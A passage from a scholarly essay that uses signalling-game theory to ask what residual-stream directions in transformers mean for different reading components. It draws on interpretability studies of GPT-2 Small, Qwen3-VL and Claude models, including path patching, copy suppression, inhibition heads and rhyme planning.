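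How we describe what each neuron does can reverse our conclusion. In the earlier example, two neurons read the French direction with opposite signs, and the first raises the scores of French words while the second raises those of English words. Suppose each neuron adds 1 to its words' scores when active and nothing otherwise, and half the passages are in French and half in English. For each neuron, we can record either whether it is active or how much it raises the scores of French words relative to English words, measured from that neuron's average.

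| | French passage | English passage |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's activity | active | silent |
| Second neuron's activity | silent | active |
| First neuron's effect on the lead of French words | +½ | −½ |
| Second neuron's effect on the lead of French words | +½ | −½ |

How much the signal tells us about the act depends on how we describe the act, even though the network is the same. If the act is being active or silent, the neurons respond in opposite ways, and after pooling the signal carries 1 bit about the language and none about the act, which is Zollman's pattern for a report. If the act is favouring French or English words, the neurons respond alike, and the signal carries 1 bit about the language and 1 bit about the act. Under this second description, if the same two values covered more than two languages or kinds of text, the signal would determine the act but only part of the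 state, as with the bell.

The inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small is a real case of readers that seem to respond alike. Its sign determines whether a mover head avoids the first or the second name in the sentence, whatever the names are. Suppose for simplicity that the repeated name is equally likely to be John or Mary, and equally likely to be the first or second name. The signal then carries 1 of the 2 bits about this state, namely which position the mover heads should avoid. It carries no information about whether the model's answer is "John" or "Mary", because that also depends on which name is in which position. The signal is therefore a broadcast order if attention counts as an act, but it looks like a report about the sentence if only the output word does.

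Readers in a real transformer also receive totals to which many writers have contributed. Skyrms also has a simple model of this, in which three senders each observe one of two equally likely states and each get it wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The receiver can count the signals but can't tell who sent which. It does best to follow the majority, which reduces its error rate to 2.8%. Each signal carries 0.53 bits about the state and slightly more, 0.56 bits, about the receiver's act, because the receiver counts that signal when it decides. Comparing the bits would therefore classify each signal as slightly more of an order than a report, even though the senders only pass on what they see. A small difference between the two quantities is therefore weak evidence about whether a direction in a trained model is an order or a report.

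Finally, pooling readers requires choosing which ones to include and how to weight them. Zollman's two receivers count equally, but a vector in an early layer is available to thousands of later neurons, most of which may hardly respond to it. Suppose that one reader in ten switches from A2 to A1 when a signal changes, and the rest always perform A2. The signal carries a full bit about the act of the reader that responds but only 0.05 bits about the pooled act, so it would look like a report merely because most readers don't respond to it.

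Leaving out the unresponsive readers solves that problem, but we still have to decide how to weight the rest. Suppose ten readers respond to a shared signal, nine in one way and one in the opposite way. If we weight them equally, the signal carries 0.53 bits about the pooled act. If we weight them by their effects on the output, and the tenth reader has as much effect as the other nine combined, it carries none. Even the effects may not give a definite set of weights, because components can stand in for one another, as some heads in GPT-2 Small partly do when its main induction heads fail.

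## Working out a signal's content for each reader and for the whole network

Mutual information measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state, but not which state the signal is about. A signal that occurs only in French passages can carry as many bits as one that occurs only in Italian passages. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) defines two kinds of content that do identify states. A signal's informational content depends only on which states the sender sends it in. Its functional content also depends on what the receiver does in response and how well that response works.

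### Informational and functional content

The informational content of a signal is the list of each state's probability given that signal. If there are four equally likely states and the sender sends $M$ only in the second, the content of $M$ is ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩, or "state 2". If $M$ doesn't change any of the probabilities, it has no informational content. The receiver's response doesn't affect the content, even if the receiver always chooses the worst possible act.

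Functional content requires more. Some selection process has to keep the sender's and receiver's rules at an equilibrium, and the receiver has to respond to $M$ differently from at least one other signal. Shea and colleagues then calculate a baseline, which is the average payoff if the receiver ignored all signals and always performed the act that does best on average. They look for states in which the sender sends $M$ and the response to it pays more than the baseline. They give each of these states a weight and scale the weights to sum to one. If both players always get the same payoff, the weight of state $S_i$ before scaling is

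$$x_i = P(S_i \mid M)\,\max(0,\; v_i - \bar{v})$$

where $v_i$ is what the response to $M$ pays in that state and $\bar{v}$ is the baseline. (If the players' payoffs differ, both have to beat their own baselines, and the smaller excess counts.)

In their bottleneck case, the two contents come apart. There are three equally likely states but only two signals, and both players get these payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
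|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4 |

The sender sends $M_1$ in states 1 and 2, and $M_2$ in state 3. The receiver performs act 1 on $M_1$ and act 3 on $M_2$, which is the best the players can do with two signals. The baseline is the payoff of 4 they would get if the receiver always performed act 3. On $M_1$ the players get 7 in state 1, which beats the baseline, and 4 in state 2, which equals it. The functional content of $M_1$ is therefore "state 1", although its informational content is "state 1 or state 2", with equal probabilities. If the players got 4.1 from act 1 in state 2, that state would also enter the functional content, but with a weight of only 3%.

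Shea and colleagues want a second kind of content, functional content, mainly because a list of probabilities can't be false. In one of their examples, high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do. Females gain only by mating with high-quality males, so the signal's functional content is "high-quality male", and it is false when a low-quality male sends it. The paper calls this its first case of a signal that is sometimes false, but by its own definition, $M_1$ in the bottleneck is also false whenever the sender sends it in state 2.

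That result is odd, because the signal helps in state 2. Without signals, the receiver would perform act 3 in that state and get nothing, instead of the 4 it gets with them. The comparison misses this gain because the baseline is an average over all the states. The problem is worse in a network.

### Two readers of one signal

Shea and colleagues consider one sender and one receiver. The following extension to two readers, including its payoffs, is not theirs.

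Suppose a third of passages are in French ($S_1$), a third in Italian ($S_2$) and a third in English ($S_3$). A head writes $M$ on French and Italian passages and $N$ on English ones. When the head writes $M$, reader A promotes French words and reader B promotes Italian words. Both readers promote English words when it writes $N$.

| | French | Italian | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's response to $M$ | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
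| A's response to $N$ | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B's response to $M$ | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.33 |
| B's response to $N$ | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If these two responses are the only ones available, each reader's baseline is 3, the payoff from always responding as it does to $N$. A's response to $M$ beats the baseline only on French passages, so $M$ means "French" for A. It means "Italian" for B. The pair's payoffs add up to 7 on French passages and 7 on Italian ones, against a baseline of 6, so $M$ means "French or Italian" for the pair, with equal weights. $N$ means "English" for A, for B and for the pair.

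So when the head writes $M$ on an Italian passage, the signal is false for A but true for B and for the pair. Its informational content is "French or Italian" in all three cases, because that content depends only on when the head writes $M$.

The result for the pair depends on adding the payoffs. If both readers instead had to beat their baselines, as Shea and colleagues require of a sender and a receiver, $M$ would have no content for the pair. They discuss a similar case, where a signal pays off for the sender only in state 1 and for the receiver only in state 2. They suggest that the two might still share an interest in "state 1 or state 2", but they know of no principled rule that gives this result without also treating every signal that covers several states as a perfect one. Adding the payoffs gives "state 1 or state 2" in their case and doesn't change the content in the bottleneck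 case. Two receivers with the bottleneck's payoffs would get 14 and 8 on $M_1$, against a baseline of 8, so $M_1$ would still mean "state 1".

Adding payoffs makes sense only if they are on a common scale. If B's payoffs counted 1.5 times as much as A's, the total on French passages would be 7.5, the same as the new baseline, and $M$ would mean only "Italian" for the pair. $M$ would instead mean only "French" if A's payoffs counted 1.5 times as much as B's.

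The readers' disagreement also depends on how finely we divide the states. If French and Italian count as one state, "Romance language", then each reader's response to $M$ has an average payoff of 3.5 in that state. This is above the baseline of 3, so $M$ means "Romance language" for A, for B and for the pair.

### Readers that use different parts of a signal

Readers can also differ because each responds to only some of the distinctions the writer makes. Skyrms's team game has this structure when the sender broadcasts a separate signal for each of four equally likely states. The states could be a French question ($S_1$), a French statement ($S_2$), an Italian question ($S_3$) and an Italian statement ($S_4$). Reader A promotes French words on signals 1 and 2 and Italian words on signals 3 and 4. Reader B promotes a question mark on signals 1 and 3 and a full stop on signals 2 and 4. Each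 reader gets a payoff of 1 if its response suits the passage and 0 otherwise.

One way to interpret signal 1 is to ask when each reader's response to it succeeds. A's response succeeds in $S_1$ and $S_2$, so the signal means "French" for A. B's response succeeds in $S_1$ and $S_3$, so the signal means "question" for B. The two contents overlap in $S_1$, a French question.

The recipe gives "French question" for both readers. A's baseline is ½, and its response to signal 1 would have a payoff of 1 in both $S_1$ and $S_2$. But the writer never sends signal 1 in $S_2$, so $P(S_2 \mid M)$ is zero and $S_1$ gets all the weight. The same reasoning applies to B.

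This credits A with a distinction it doesn't use. A responds to signals 1 and 2 in the same way, and would do just as well if the writer swapped them. We can avoid this by merging, for each reader, the signals that reader doesn't distinguish. The merged signal then means "French" for A, with equal weights on $S_1$ and $S_2$.

In the residual stream, this is the difference between the vector a head writes and the part a reader receives. If the head from the earlier example writes $(u, 0, v)$, where $u$ encodes the language and $v$ the type of sentence, then a reader of the first coordinate receives only $u$. The recipe gives the content "French question" if the signal is the whole vector, and "French" if the signal is the value of $u$.

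We can't work out the pair's content from the readers' contents alone. In the first example, $M$ meant "French" for one reader and "Italian" for the other, and the pair's content was "French or Italian". Here the readers' contents are "French" and "question", and the pair's content is "French and question". To know which way to combine them, we need the payoffs and the states in which the writer sends the signal.

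### One loss in place of separate payoffs

A signalling game specifies its payoffs, but a transformer has only its training loss. For a language model, this loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, so the logarithm of that probability can serve as the payoff on a text.

A loss can be treated as a payoff whether or not components want anything. Artiga defends applying evolutionary models to the brain in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* by pointing out that a payoff in these models measures whether a strategy spreads or persists. He takes from Cao three kinds of reward for neurons: a neuron's activity may help the cell itself survive, help a group of neurons that does well, or help the whole organism reproduce. These rewards can conflict. A transformer's components have only the shared loss, apart from extras such as weight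 decay, a common penalty on large weights.

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) already described neural networks as games with a structured communication protocol, in which sums over the network's paths determine how the players interact.

Gradient descent takes the place of selection, but it reaches something weaker than the strict equilibria of Lewis's game. The gradient for each weight measures how the loss changes when that weight moves slightly and the others stay fixed, which resembles asking whether one player would gain by changing its rule alone. When every gradient is zero, no small change to a single weight reduces the loss to first order. A large change still might, and some changes don't affect the loss at all, such as rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Training also usually stops before the gradients reach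 zero. A trained network therefore meets the equilibrium condition for functional content only roughly.

A shared loss also raises a problem for reader-relative content. If A and B both receive the total payoff, as players with a common interest do, then $M$ gives each of them a payoff of 7 on both French and Italian passages, against a baseline of 6. $M$ therefore means "French or Italian" for A, for B and for the pair. It had different contents for the two readers earlier only because the example gave each reader its own payoffs. In a network, we have to estimate how much of the total is due to each reader.

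### Removing the signal from one reader

One way to estimate a reader's share is the test for use described earlier, in which an experimenter removes the signal from that reader's input alone. Let $L(x)$ be the loss of the intact model on text $x$, and let $L_r(x)$ be its loss when reader $r$ receives a constant instead of the signal. The gain from letting $r$ read the signal is

$$g_r(x) = L_r(x) - L(x)$$

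and the average of $g_r$ over all the French passages, for example, is the reader's gain in that state.

The choice of constant matters. Common choices are zero, the component's average output, and its output on another text. To measure how well a model could have done without a component, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace its output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. This closely matches Shea and colleagues' baseline, in which the receiver performs the best act it can without signals.

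Li and Janson argue that these other replacements delete information and may also give later components false information, for instance by making them treat the text as a different text. In the task where GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, replacing the median component's output with the best constant caused 11% as much loss as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average output, and 18% as much as using its output on another text. Most of the loss that the usual methods measured therefore came from a bad replacement. The same technique works on a single connection, by replacing what one component supplies to one input of another. Measuring a signal's content for a particular reader requires this version.

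This case differs from the game in two ways. First, Li and Janson compare the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, but training rewarded predicting the correct next token, so the correct token is the better standard for functional content. Second, the receiver in the game could choose any act as its baseline, but a reader with fixed weights can respond only in ways that some constant input produces.

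In the French and Italian example, suppose we measure a shared loss when A always receives $N$, the better constant for A, while B still receives the true signal.

| Total payoff | French | Italian | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers receive the signal | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| A always receives $N$ | 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Gain from letting A read the signal | +4 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Letting A read the signal adds 4 on French passages, so $M$ should have functional content for A. Comparing the rows within each state gives the expected content, "French". If we instead use the average in the second row as A's baseline, $M$ has no functional content for A, because the payoff of 7 on French and Italian passages does not exceed the baseline of 7. This average is the wrong baseline because it includes what B contributes. The within-state comparison also avoids crediting a signal for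 texts that are easy to predict with or without it.

However, this changes the recipe and gives different answers even with one receiver. Without signals, the receiver in the bottleneck would always perform act 3. Relative to that, the signals add 5 in state 1, 4 in state 2 and nothing in state 3. $M_1$ now means "state 1 or state 2", with weights of 5/9 and 4/9, so it is no longer false when the sender sends it in state 2. But $M_2$ loses its content, because the receiver would have performed act 3 anyway. Under this recipe, any signal that produces the default response has no content, even if it is perfectly reliable.

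Removing a signal from one reader at a time also fails when readers can replace each other. Suppose two readers both promote the right word and either is enough. Removing the signal from just one of them doesn't change the model's prediction, so by this test the signal has no functional content for either, even though the model can't predict the word when the signal is removed from both. GPT-2 Small's induction heads are a milder case, because nearby heads can do part of their work.

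### Where a reader begins and ends

These calculations assume that we know what counts as one reader. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* counts each attention head as three readers, one each for its queries, keys and values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that researchers who trace circuits usually take whole heads and MLP blocks as their units, but some use individual neurons or features found by sparse autoencoders. All the components downstream of the writer, which together produce the model's output, could also count as one reader.

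The choice can change the content. Suppose that A and B are the query and value inputs of one head, and that their payoffs add up as before. Another component, C, is elsewhere in the network. Its response to $M$ has a payoff of 5 on French passages, 1 on Italian ones and 0 on English ones, and its response to $N$ has payoffs of 2, 2 and 5. C's baseline is also 3. The table gives the content of $M$ by the original recipe, which uses an average baseline, and by the within-state comparison. Each pair of numbers gives the excess on French passages, then on Italian ones.

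| What counts as the reader | Excess over the average baseline | Content | Excess within each state | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query input | +3, −2 | French | +4, −1 | French |
| The value input | −2, +3 | Italian | −1, +4 | Italian |
| The whole head | +1, +1 | French or Italian | +3, +3 | French or Italian |
| Everything downstream | +3, −1 | French | +6, +2 | French or Italian, weighted 3 to 1 |

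The signal and the network are the same in every row, but the content differs. Moving from the query input to the whole head adds a state to the content under both comparisons. Moving from the head to everything downstream removes that state under the original recipe and shifts the weights towards French under the other comparison.

In a real head, the payoffs of the inputs don't add up, because the head multiplies its attention weights by its values. Suppose that a signal raises the attention to some token from 0.2 to 0.8 through the query, and raises the useful part of that token's value from 1 to 3. This requires the signal to be present at both positions. The head's contribution rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a gain of 2.2. Removing the signal from the query alone reduces the contribution by 1.8, and removing it from the value alone reduces it by 1.6. These losses sum to 3.4, more than the whole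 gain, because the effect of each input depends on the other. We can measure the signal's total effect on the head, but there is no single correct way to divide it between the query and the value.

### Whether networks divide into senders and receivers

Godfrey-Smith and Cao, two of the three philosophers who devised the recipe, have questioned whether it is clear what counts as a sender or receiver inside a brain. In a passage that Artiga quotes, Godfrey-Smith observes that we could describe almost any neuron's firing as a signal, as receiving one or as sending another, depending on how we divide up the network. In *Signaling in the Brain*, Cao considers whether the functional unit might be the synapse or the glial cell (a non-neuronal brain cell) instead of the neuron.

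Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, argues that the sender-receiver model is difficult to apply to the brain because the brain mixes roles that the model separates. In particular, the sender is hard to separate from the sign, since a neuron's activity is both something the neuron does and something other neurons respond to. He contrasts this with a Turing machine, which writes marks on a tape and reads them later. The residual stream is closer to the tape, because a vector written by a head stays there until something overwrites or cancels it. However, the sender and receiver roles are still mixed, since nearly every head and neuron both reads and writes.

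On Cao's account, as Artiga describes it, a receiver has to be an agent that can act in the world to affect its own outcomes, and it has to respond flexibly. A neuron doesn't qualify because it acts only on other cells. *Evolving Enactivism* quotes her conclusion that the whole organism is the best example of a system that uses semantic information. By that standard, an attention head or a neuron in a transformer would not qualify as a receiver either. The whole network comes closer because its output leaves the network, but it is doubtful that this output affects the network's own outcomes once training has ended.

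Artiga replies that receivers don't have to be agents, only mechanisms with the function of responding to a signal. He also thinks research can identify these mechanisms and their boundaries, and uses face perception as his example. One hypothesis is that the brain's occipital face area does the early processing and sends the result to the fusiform face area. Another reverses their roles. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still recognise that something is a face, which is evidence against the first hypothesis. Neuroscientists can therefore test which area is the sender and which is the receiver.

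They can also test how large the receiver is. In one experiment that Artiga describes, people learned to identify invented objects called greebles, after which a region in the right half of the brain no longer responded significantly more to faces than to greebles. This suggested that the region serves expertise in general. Defenders of a specialised face area answered that the experiment had measured too large a region, which included a neighbouring area that responds to bodies. Artiga concludes that there is no general reason to think the choice between a mechanism A, the combination A+B and the larger A+B+C must be arbitrary. (He argues separately that signalling models can handle neurons with many connections.)

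His reply works at least as well for transformers as for brains. The architecture fixes where each head and neuron begins and ends, and researchers can remove a signal from a single input, which is far harder in a brain. But the reply addresses only the objection that the boundaries are arbitrary. In the face example, the rival hypotheses can't both be true, so evidence can decide between them. By contrast, the query input, the whole head and everything downstream all exist and all respond to $M$. Researchers could measure each one's gain correctly and still find a different content for each.

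## Directions in language models that several components use differently

A map of the weights, such as *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows only which connections are possible. To find out what one reader gains from a signal, an experimenter has to change that reader's input alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method that most researchers now use, path patching. (This is Kevin Wang, not the Richard Wang who made the map.)

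### Changing what one reader receives

Path patching needs a writer, a reader and two texts. The original text might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the alternative might be the same sentence with three unrelated names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the method as four runs of the model. The first two runs process one text each and store every head's output. The third processes the original text again, with the writer's output taken from the alternative text and the other heads held at their stored values, to find the input the reader would now receive. In the fourth run, the reader gets that input, all the other readers get their usual input, and the later layers respond normally.

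If $w$ is what the writer adds on the original text and $w'$ is what it adds on the alternative, the reader's input changes from $h$ to

$$h + (w' - w)$$

while the other readers still receive $h$. In Wang and colleagues' version, the change can also pass through any MLPs between the writer and the reader, so the reader's input includes those MLPs' reactions. *HydraHead* (2026) still describes the method in much the same terms.

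Redundancy can make the results misleading. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy "Mary" to the output, which they called name movers. Knocking out all three reduced the gap between the scores of "Mary" and the other name by only 5%, because other heads took over. So a small effect on the output doesn't show that a reader didn't use the signal. It helps to also record the reader's own response, such as where a head attends.

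Normalisation is another problem. Altering the input usually changes its length, so normalisation rescales everything the reader receives, including signals the experimenter didn't mean to change. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) avoided this in one experiment by fixing the scale at its original value. But fixing the scale would also hide real effects that work through normalisation, such as those of the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied.

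The third problem is that an edit can produce inputs that the model never normally encounters. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from a task where GPT-2 should complete a text with a number. Corrupting two heads with noise made a number less likely, but replacing their outputs with those from another text that also called for a number had no effect. The noise had probably disrupted the information that a number should come next, which both texts share.

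Editing along a single direction carries a subtler version of this risk. Suppose that the stream's first coordinate is 1 in French passages and −1 in Italian ones, but no component reads it. One reader responds to the second coordinate, which is always 0. An experimenter tests the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ by giving an Italian passage the value that French passages have along it. This changes $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the reader responds. The diagonal seems to carry the language to that reader, although the reader receives no information about the language on real passages. Merullo and colleagues discuss this illusion, citing Makelov and colleagues, as a possible objection to their own experiments.

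Two components can use the same direction differently during the forward pass that computes a single next token. A model can also use the same direction for different purposes on different texts, possibly through the same components. Only the first case matches a signalling game in which several receivers respond to one signal.

### Copy suppression

GPT-2 Small's early layers tend to complete "All's fair in love and" with "love". Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues named this copy suppression.

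When earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, they write along that word's unembedding direction, and the unembedding raises the word's score. Head 10.7 reads the same direction through its query, attends to the earlier occurrence of the word, and writes in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.

The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query made only of one token's unembedding vector and compared it with the keys of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to each token, and for 84.70% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. On ordinary web text, the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions when they removed everything it does except copy suppression.

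In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary". Two negative heads, 10.7 and the similar 11.10, normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". McDougall and colleagues isolated the name movers' effect on these two heads by replacing only what the heads receive from the name movers, using outputs from a text with unrelated names. The difference in attention between the two names fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so the negative heads' preference for "Mary" came from the name movers' prediction.

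A third group of readers, the backup heads, respond in yet another way. All three groups are active in the same forward pass.

| Reader | Response when the name movers predict a name | Effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Reads the prediction directly | Raises it |
| Negative heads | Attend more to the name | Lower it |
| Backup heads | Attend less to the name | Raise it less than they otherwise would |

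These readers do not all rely on the same direction. When McDougall and colleagues let head 10.7 use only unembedding directions to decide where to attend, they preserved just 25% of its effect, or 61% after allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers per token. In the sentences about Mary and John, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding direction mattered slightly more to the head than the part along it. Both negative heads still read the unembedding direction, since adding more of the part along it made them attend more to the name. The backup heads read the same vector as the unembedding but probably don't depend on the same direction.

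The sufficiency test gives different results for the unembedding and head 10.7. At the unembedding, the direction for "love" consistently raises that word's score, like the French direction in the earlier example, so the signal looks like an order. Head 10.7's response also depends on whether "love" occurs earlier in the text, because the head attends to that earlier occurrence. For the head, the signal is closer to a report that the earlier layers are predicting "love".

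The signal's functional content also differs between readers, if we measure it by how much the prediction improves when each reader receives the signal. Giving it to the unembedding helps when the next word is "love", while giving it to head 10.7 mostly helps when the next word is something else, because the head lowers the score of "love". McDougall and colleagues found that the head worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves, though it reduces the model's error on average. They suggest that it may correct overconfidence.

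Head 11.10 reads the stream after head 10.7 has written to it. When 10.7 lowers a word's score, 11.10 has less of the prediction left to suppress, and if 10.7 fails, 11.10 suppresses more. The order of the readers therefore affects how strongly each responds.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) later found that the same two heads play a role in another task, in which a statement in the text conflicts with a fact that GPT-2 has learned. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 33% and 37% of the total contribution against the answer given in the text. Copy suppression would predict this, because the model could copy that answer from the text. McDougall and colleagues also found heads of this type in GPT-2 Medium, and weaker ones in Pythia models, but did not work out their mechanism.

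### The inhibition signal

The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of a signal from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching on the name movers' queries to trace this signal to four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend mostly to the second "John". When they fed the name movers' queries these heads' outputs from a sentence with unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

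The signal has two parts, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them using sentences in which one part was reversed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a regression in which the weights were 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name. Merullo and colleagues later isolated a single direction that carries the position part.

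At the mover head, this direction looks imperative, as discussed earlier, but its effect on the answer is weaker. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal between matched sentences, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by 97.5%, but the model gave the other name only 35% of the time. A baseline edit scored −8% and 0% on the same measures, and a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. These results are fairly good evidence against the illusion described above, because Merullo and colleagues found their directions in the weights rather than choosing them for their effect on the answer.

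The same heads also help the model keep track of lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a shopping list, then repeated the items in a different order without the last one, which the model had to supply. Varying the signal along three inhibition directions made the mover head attend to different positions in the list, with each position corresponding to a region of signal values. Setting the signal to the region for the correct position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. The signal seems to select a position regardless of which item is there, much like an order to attend to the third item.

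The inhibition heads' signal could still be a report that an item has been repeated. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names were repeated. The model preferred "John" in 23% of these texts, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. The inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary". If they signal that "Mary" is repeated, the signal is correct as a report but wrong as an instruction to avoid "Mary". The model's errors suggest that the name movers often act on it anyway. This explanation is tentative because Wang and colleagues did not trace the signal in these texts.

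Some evidence suggests that the signal is nearly private to the mover heads. Path patching directly to the output found large effects only for a few heads in later layers, so the inhibition heads act mainly through other components. The negative heads could also read the inhibition signal. But when McDougall and colleagues changed only those heads' input from the name movers, their attention no longer favored "Mary", even though the inhibition signal still reached them. The signal apparently had little influence on that preference. On ordinary text, inhibition head 8.10 has a noticeable direct effect on the model's predictions, so its output as a whole is not private to the mover heads, even if the position signal is. Nobody has tested every component that might read the position signal's direction.

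The task doesn't require this signal. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer, two-head model on a symbolic version of the task, and it answered perfectly. One head writes roughly the sum of the two names' vectors, and the other writes the correct name's vector minus the incorrect name's, so the incorrect name largely cancels. Both outputs go straight to the unembedding. GPT-2 may therefore have developed its relay because it was trained on varied text, where a general way to select positions is useful.

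Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, from one inhibition head to one mover head. The evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head in the first layer eliminated 89.6% of the gap between the names' scores. A head in the first layer can't read an inhibition signal from an earlier head, and removing it affects every later component that depends on its output. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-7B uses such a signal.

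### Pointers in larger models

A vision-language model provides a clearer test of which components use a position signal. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They paired runs that had different images and questions, so that the model's answer would show which kind of information an edit had moved.

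Sixteen binding heads work at the word for the shape and write a pointer to the matching panel. In 85.9% of cases, replacing their outputs with those from the other run made the model read the panel that the other run had selected. Another sixteen, the relay heads, carry the pointer to the position where the model answers.

Gandikota and colleagues tested which components used the pointer by letting only the relay heads read the altered values at the word for the shape. The answer changed as expected in 89.0% of cases. When they instead kept the altered pointer in the stream but gave the relay heads the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Many components could read the pointer, but only the relay heads needed to read it for this answer. This is stronger evidence of a nearly private signal than anyone has for GPT-2, although sixteen heads share the signal. The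 researchers found the same types of heads in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

When several panels contain the shape, the model lists their letters, separated by commas. Gandikota and colleagues copied the residual stream at a comma, one layer at a time, into the answering position of a run that asked about another shape. At layers 20 and 21, the copied vector acted as a record of how far the list had got. In about 98% of cases in a targeted test, the model continued from that point to the next panel containing the shape it had been asked about. At layers 22 to 28, the copied vector instead sent the model to the panel that the run it came from would have read next.

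By the sufficiency test, the vector changes from something like a report to something like an order within a few layers. The early version determines a panel only in combination with the locations of the requested shape, while the later version determines it alone. Because the kind of signal at a single token position can change between layers, a test has to specify the layer at which a component reads it.

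### Planned rhyme words

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that a Claude model represents possible rhyme words before it starts the line they could end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar case in a newer Claude model. A rhyme word represented this early could be a forecast of how the line will end, a plan for ending it, or both.

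After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the Jacobian lens (J-lens) shows "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the stream's values along the J-lens vectors for "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

The change in the last word is not very informative. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make a word more likely now or later, and the exchange applied at every position, including the one where the model chose the last word. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative because it came before the rhyming word. Some components must have used the represented rhyme to choose a word that leads up to it.

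For those components, the vector is partly a report, because the word "fight" doesn't determine "coming" until they combine it with the grammar and meaning of the line so far. For whatever later produces the rhyme, the vector is closer to an order. Anscombe's grocery list suggests that the signal as a whole is at least partly a plan, since after the exchange the model changed the line to fit the vector. If the signal were only a forecast, the line would have stayed the same and the forecast would have been wrong.

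However, the experiment did not separately test the components that read the rhyme vector. A follow-up could change the vector only for the components that produce the middle of the line, and then only for those that produce its end. It could also force an unsuitable word into the middle. The vector would look more like a plan if the model then steered back towards "fight", while a change in the vector to another word would fit a forecast, although people revise plans too.

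### One concept and several uses

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different operations can use the same J-lens vector. They replaced "France" with "China" in the residual stream while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed sentences about France's capital, language or continent. In each case the model gave the answer for China.

They extended this to countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each. The exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may represent small numbers in some other way. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present.

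These vectors look like reports, because the answer depends on the question as well as the country. But the experiment compares uses across prompts, each with only one question, so the results don't show that a component for capitals and another for languages both respond to "France" in the same forward pass. One set of components might combine the country with whatever property the question is about.

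Even a vector defined by its tendency to produce a word does not necessarily make the model say that word immediately. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have planted a thought, added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked the model what it had detected. The model did not name lightning until the point in its answer where it had to report the thought.

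Some uses of a fact do not depend on its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language was clear but never named, and swapped that language's vector for another's. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks.

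In this model, then, the vector that represents the passage's language does not also cause the model to write in that language. The running example, in which one French direction has both uses, may therefore be unrealistic for some models. However, the exchange covered only the question's tokens, so components that continued the passage could still get the language from the passage itself.

A test with line lengths gives a similar result. When the model had to continue a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its lines at the right length, although no number appeared in the lens. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When prompted for the length, the model output "46", or "65" after the same swap. When prompted for the first letter of the number, it output "F", or "S" after the swap. The model had the information in every case, but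 used the J-space only when it had to report or work with the number.

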